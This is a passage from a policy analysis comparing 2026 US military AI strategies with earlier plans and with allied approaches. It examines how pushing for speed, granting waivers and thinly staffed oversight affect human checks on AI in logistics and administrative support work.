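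The memorandum contains nothing on human judgement or human control. Its passage on "Responsible AI" deals with ideological "tuning" of models and with vendors' limits on lawful military use. The memorandum did not repeal the rules on judgement in other documents, such as the weapons directive and the Marine Corps order. But Hegseth told the digital and AI office to make all the department's AI guidance consistent with the memorandum, which gives officials a reason to rewrite those rules and little indication of what to keep. In June the White House partly addressed the omission by requiring national security AI to be controllable.

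The memorandum goes further than the older plans on jobs. Staff are supposed to redesign each process as if AI had existed when it was created, not just add AI to existing work. For the purchase of headsets, an office would ask whether anyone needs to write a request at all, and might then remove the clerk's step or the officer's. This would save time but might also remove the second signature that catches mistakes and fraud. Hegseth sets no target for cutting staff, so the effect on jobs will depend on how each office carries out the redesign.

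The older plans remain in place, so a Marine Corps office still owes its quarterly report and its checks on systems that affect safety or rights. But if those checks take three months, a project leader can take the delay to the new Barrier Removal Board, which may waive any requirement not set by law. The board presumably cannot override White House rules, so a check that also appears in a presidential or budget office memo is less likely to be waived than one that appears only in a Marine Corps plan. The 2021 naval strategy faces slower pressure, because the basic research it was meant to protect rarely produces something a user can demonstrate in six months.

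The office that supports the seven projects used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but in 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline its work. Andrew Mapes, then its acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move was letting it work much faster. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and expects existing programmes to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

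Outsiders may find it harder to follow what the office does. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging it to share more information with the public, as it had done under its old name. Internal oversight is also thin. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported from a GAO audit that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, a month after Hegseth's memorandum. Three people could not closely examine every project if each military department, command and agency proposed its three.

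### The Air Force and Navy follow

Of the American strategies, the Air Force's covers support work most clearly, in two of its five mission areas. "Readiness & Sustainment" includes keeping aircraft and other equipment available, making maintenance more efficient and improving supply chains. "Enterprise Optimization & Workforce Augmentation" includes back-office functions, personnel management and a general AI assistant for everyone. The Department of the Air Force wants this to free people for "higher-value tasks", and describes AI as an addition to human decision-making.

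"Mission Owners" are responsible and have authority to make decisions within their own area. In maintenance, that could be the officer who runs repairs for a type of aircraft. The department warns, with good reason, that leaving AI to IT staff would cut projects off from people who understand the work. A maintenance officer is more likely than a programmer to know that a missing fault report often means a busy night shift.

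But Mission Owners also have the "primary responsibility" to deliver capability at speed. An officer has little reason to look for faults in a forecasting tool if the same officer needs it, has to deliver it quickly and decides whether it is good enough. The Air Force could avoid this by giving the final decision on safety to someone else. It has promised follow-up guidance with charts that set out who may decide what. It has also left the details of delivery to a later implementation plan, which is why the strategy has no dated targets.

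The Air Force is moving its data and AI board "from a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision instead of working through an exhaustive checklist, and to match the amount of assurance to the risk of the mission. This approach is sound if testers also require more evidence for riskier uses. Forty test letters may be enough for a drafting tool, but forty recordings of cracked gearboxes would be too few for a repair alert. The Air Force strategy also requires fallback mechanisms, which matter in maintenance because squadrons must be able to inspect their aircraft when the software is down.

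The Navy's new strategy applies to the Navy and the Marine Corps. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the seven-page document, which the U.S. Navy announced on 14 July, although MeriTalk dates its release to 15 June. The strategy sets far more deadlines than the Air Force's. By the end of December 2026, when the first quarter of fiscal year 2027 ends, the department is due to bring in at least five AI capabilities or supporting technologies, make its inventory the authoritative register of naval AI and start holding a hackathon every quarter. A tool that automatically marks documents' classification is due by the end of March 2027. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the department keeps its promises, but it could meet the target of five with tools that nobody uses.

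The Navy's main measure is "mean time to effect", the average time it takes to turn data into an operational result, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. For supply, this might be the time between ships reporting that they are using more pump seals and depots raising their stocks.

The measure depends heavily on when timing stops. Suppose a depot takes ten days to adjust its stock levels if a technician checks the change, and six days without the check. The unchecked method looks 40% faster. But if a quarter of the unchecked changes are wrong, and each takes another 20 days to notice and correct, the average time to a correct stock level is 11 days, one day longer than with the check. Skipping the check saves time only if fewer than one change in five is wrong. The Navy could avoid rewarding quick mistakes by measuring the time until the result is right.

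The strategy repeats, almost word for word, Hegseth's position that speed matters more than perfect alignment. It also aims to push decisions about risk to the lowest level. For oil filters, this would save a great deal of time, since a depot supervisor knows more about them than an admiral. But it fits poorly with the department's safety rules, which require more senior officials to accept larger risks. Under those rules, a supervisor may be the wrong person to accept a risk to a ship's crew, even if he or she is the best judge of whether a seal fits.

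A new AI War Council is to set priorities and approve some wartime changes in advance, including changes to data sharing, classification and the authority to deploy AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The council might, for example, agree now that an ordering agent can spend ten times its normal limit once fighting starts. Deciding early would give officials time to consider the consequences, which they might not have during a war. But they would be deciding without knowing what the war will look like, so each approval should expire after a set period unless someone renews it.

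The Navy wants to double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by the end of fiscal 2029. This partly addresses the 2021 complaint that naval strategies neglected people. However, the target covers those who build and maintain the systems. The published accounts of the strategy include no similar figure for the storekeepers and mechanics who will have to check the systems' output.

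### Services without a comparable strategy

The US Army does not seem to have a current public AI strategy that covers support work in similar detail. Its approach is easier to see in individual programmes, such as the maintenance application that helps soldiers search repair manuals. The Royal Navy also seems to have no public AI strategy of its own for support work. It follows the Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy and the Ministry's later directive on dependable AI. The Australian Army's 2022 strategy covers support vehicles but not office software.

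France and Japan cover support work in documents for their whole defence ministries. France's 2019 strategy on AI in defence has seven priority areas, of which one covers logistics and maintenance and another covers administration and health. The Japanese defence ministry's AI policy of July 2024 also has seven priority areas, including logistics and office work. The policy presents AI partly as a response to a shrinking and ageing population, and as a support for human judgement.

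### Why the documents differ

The size of a force explains some of its priorities. Australia has a small navy and a maritime jurisdiction of more than 10 million square kilometres, so it has a strong reason to let one person direct many craft. Japan has a similar interest in saving labour because it is short of young people. But the much larger US Navy also listed reducing workloads and crews as a reason for research in 2021, and it has been short of civilian mariners for its support ships. A shortage of people seems to make any service interested in automation, but it does not explain why the American strategies of 2026 put speed first.

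Reliance on allies explains more of the Australian approach. The Australian Navy expects to operate in coalitions and buy some of its technology abroad, so it needs craft that work with allied systems, and it needs software it can change without foreign permission. American leaders have a similar worry about their own suppliers, and Hegseth's demand that vendors accept "any lawful use" is meant to stop companies from limiting how the department uses their models. Both countries are trying to keep outsiders from controlling systems they depend on, though the outsider may be a foreign government for Australia and is more often a domestic company for the United States.

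Much of the relevant federal law was the same in 2021 and 2026, so it does not explain the change in American priorities very well. It mainly affects which safeguards survive. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, and the Air Force accepts that it must still comply with laws on privacy, information security and records while it challenges other requirements that add no direct value. A commander who wants a check to last would therefore benefit from identifying the law that requires it.

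At first, the date of writing seems to best explain the differences between the strategies. The Department of the Navy had roughly the same size, allies and legal duties when it issued its two strategies, yet the first focuses on building a research base and the second on fielding tools within months. In the five years between them, language models became widely available, a new administration took office and the United States fought Iran. Cao cited the fighting in the foreword to the July strategy. But the war began seven weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, so it cannot explain that document.

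New technology cannot be the whole explanation either. Australia's defence department could study the same language models when it issued its policy on responsible AI in March 2026, yet the policy emphasised Accountable Officers and controls in proportion to the consequences. It is fairer to compare this policy with the White House memorandum of June, which also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, than with Hegseth's document, which sets a pace for adoption. Even so, the American services took their wording on speed from Hegseth, which suggests that political leaders' preferences matter more than the year or the technology.

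The Marine Corps plan shows how slowly those preferences can reach a service. It came out three months after the administration changed, but its safeguards were still based on the previous administration's guidance. The policies a plan cites are therefore a better guide to whose priorities it reflects than its publication date.
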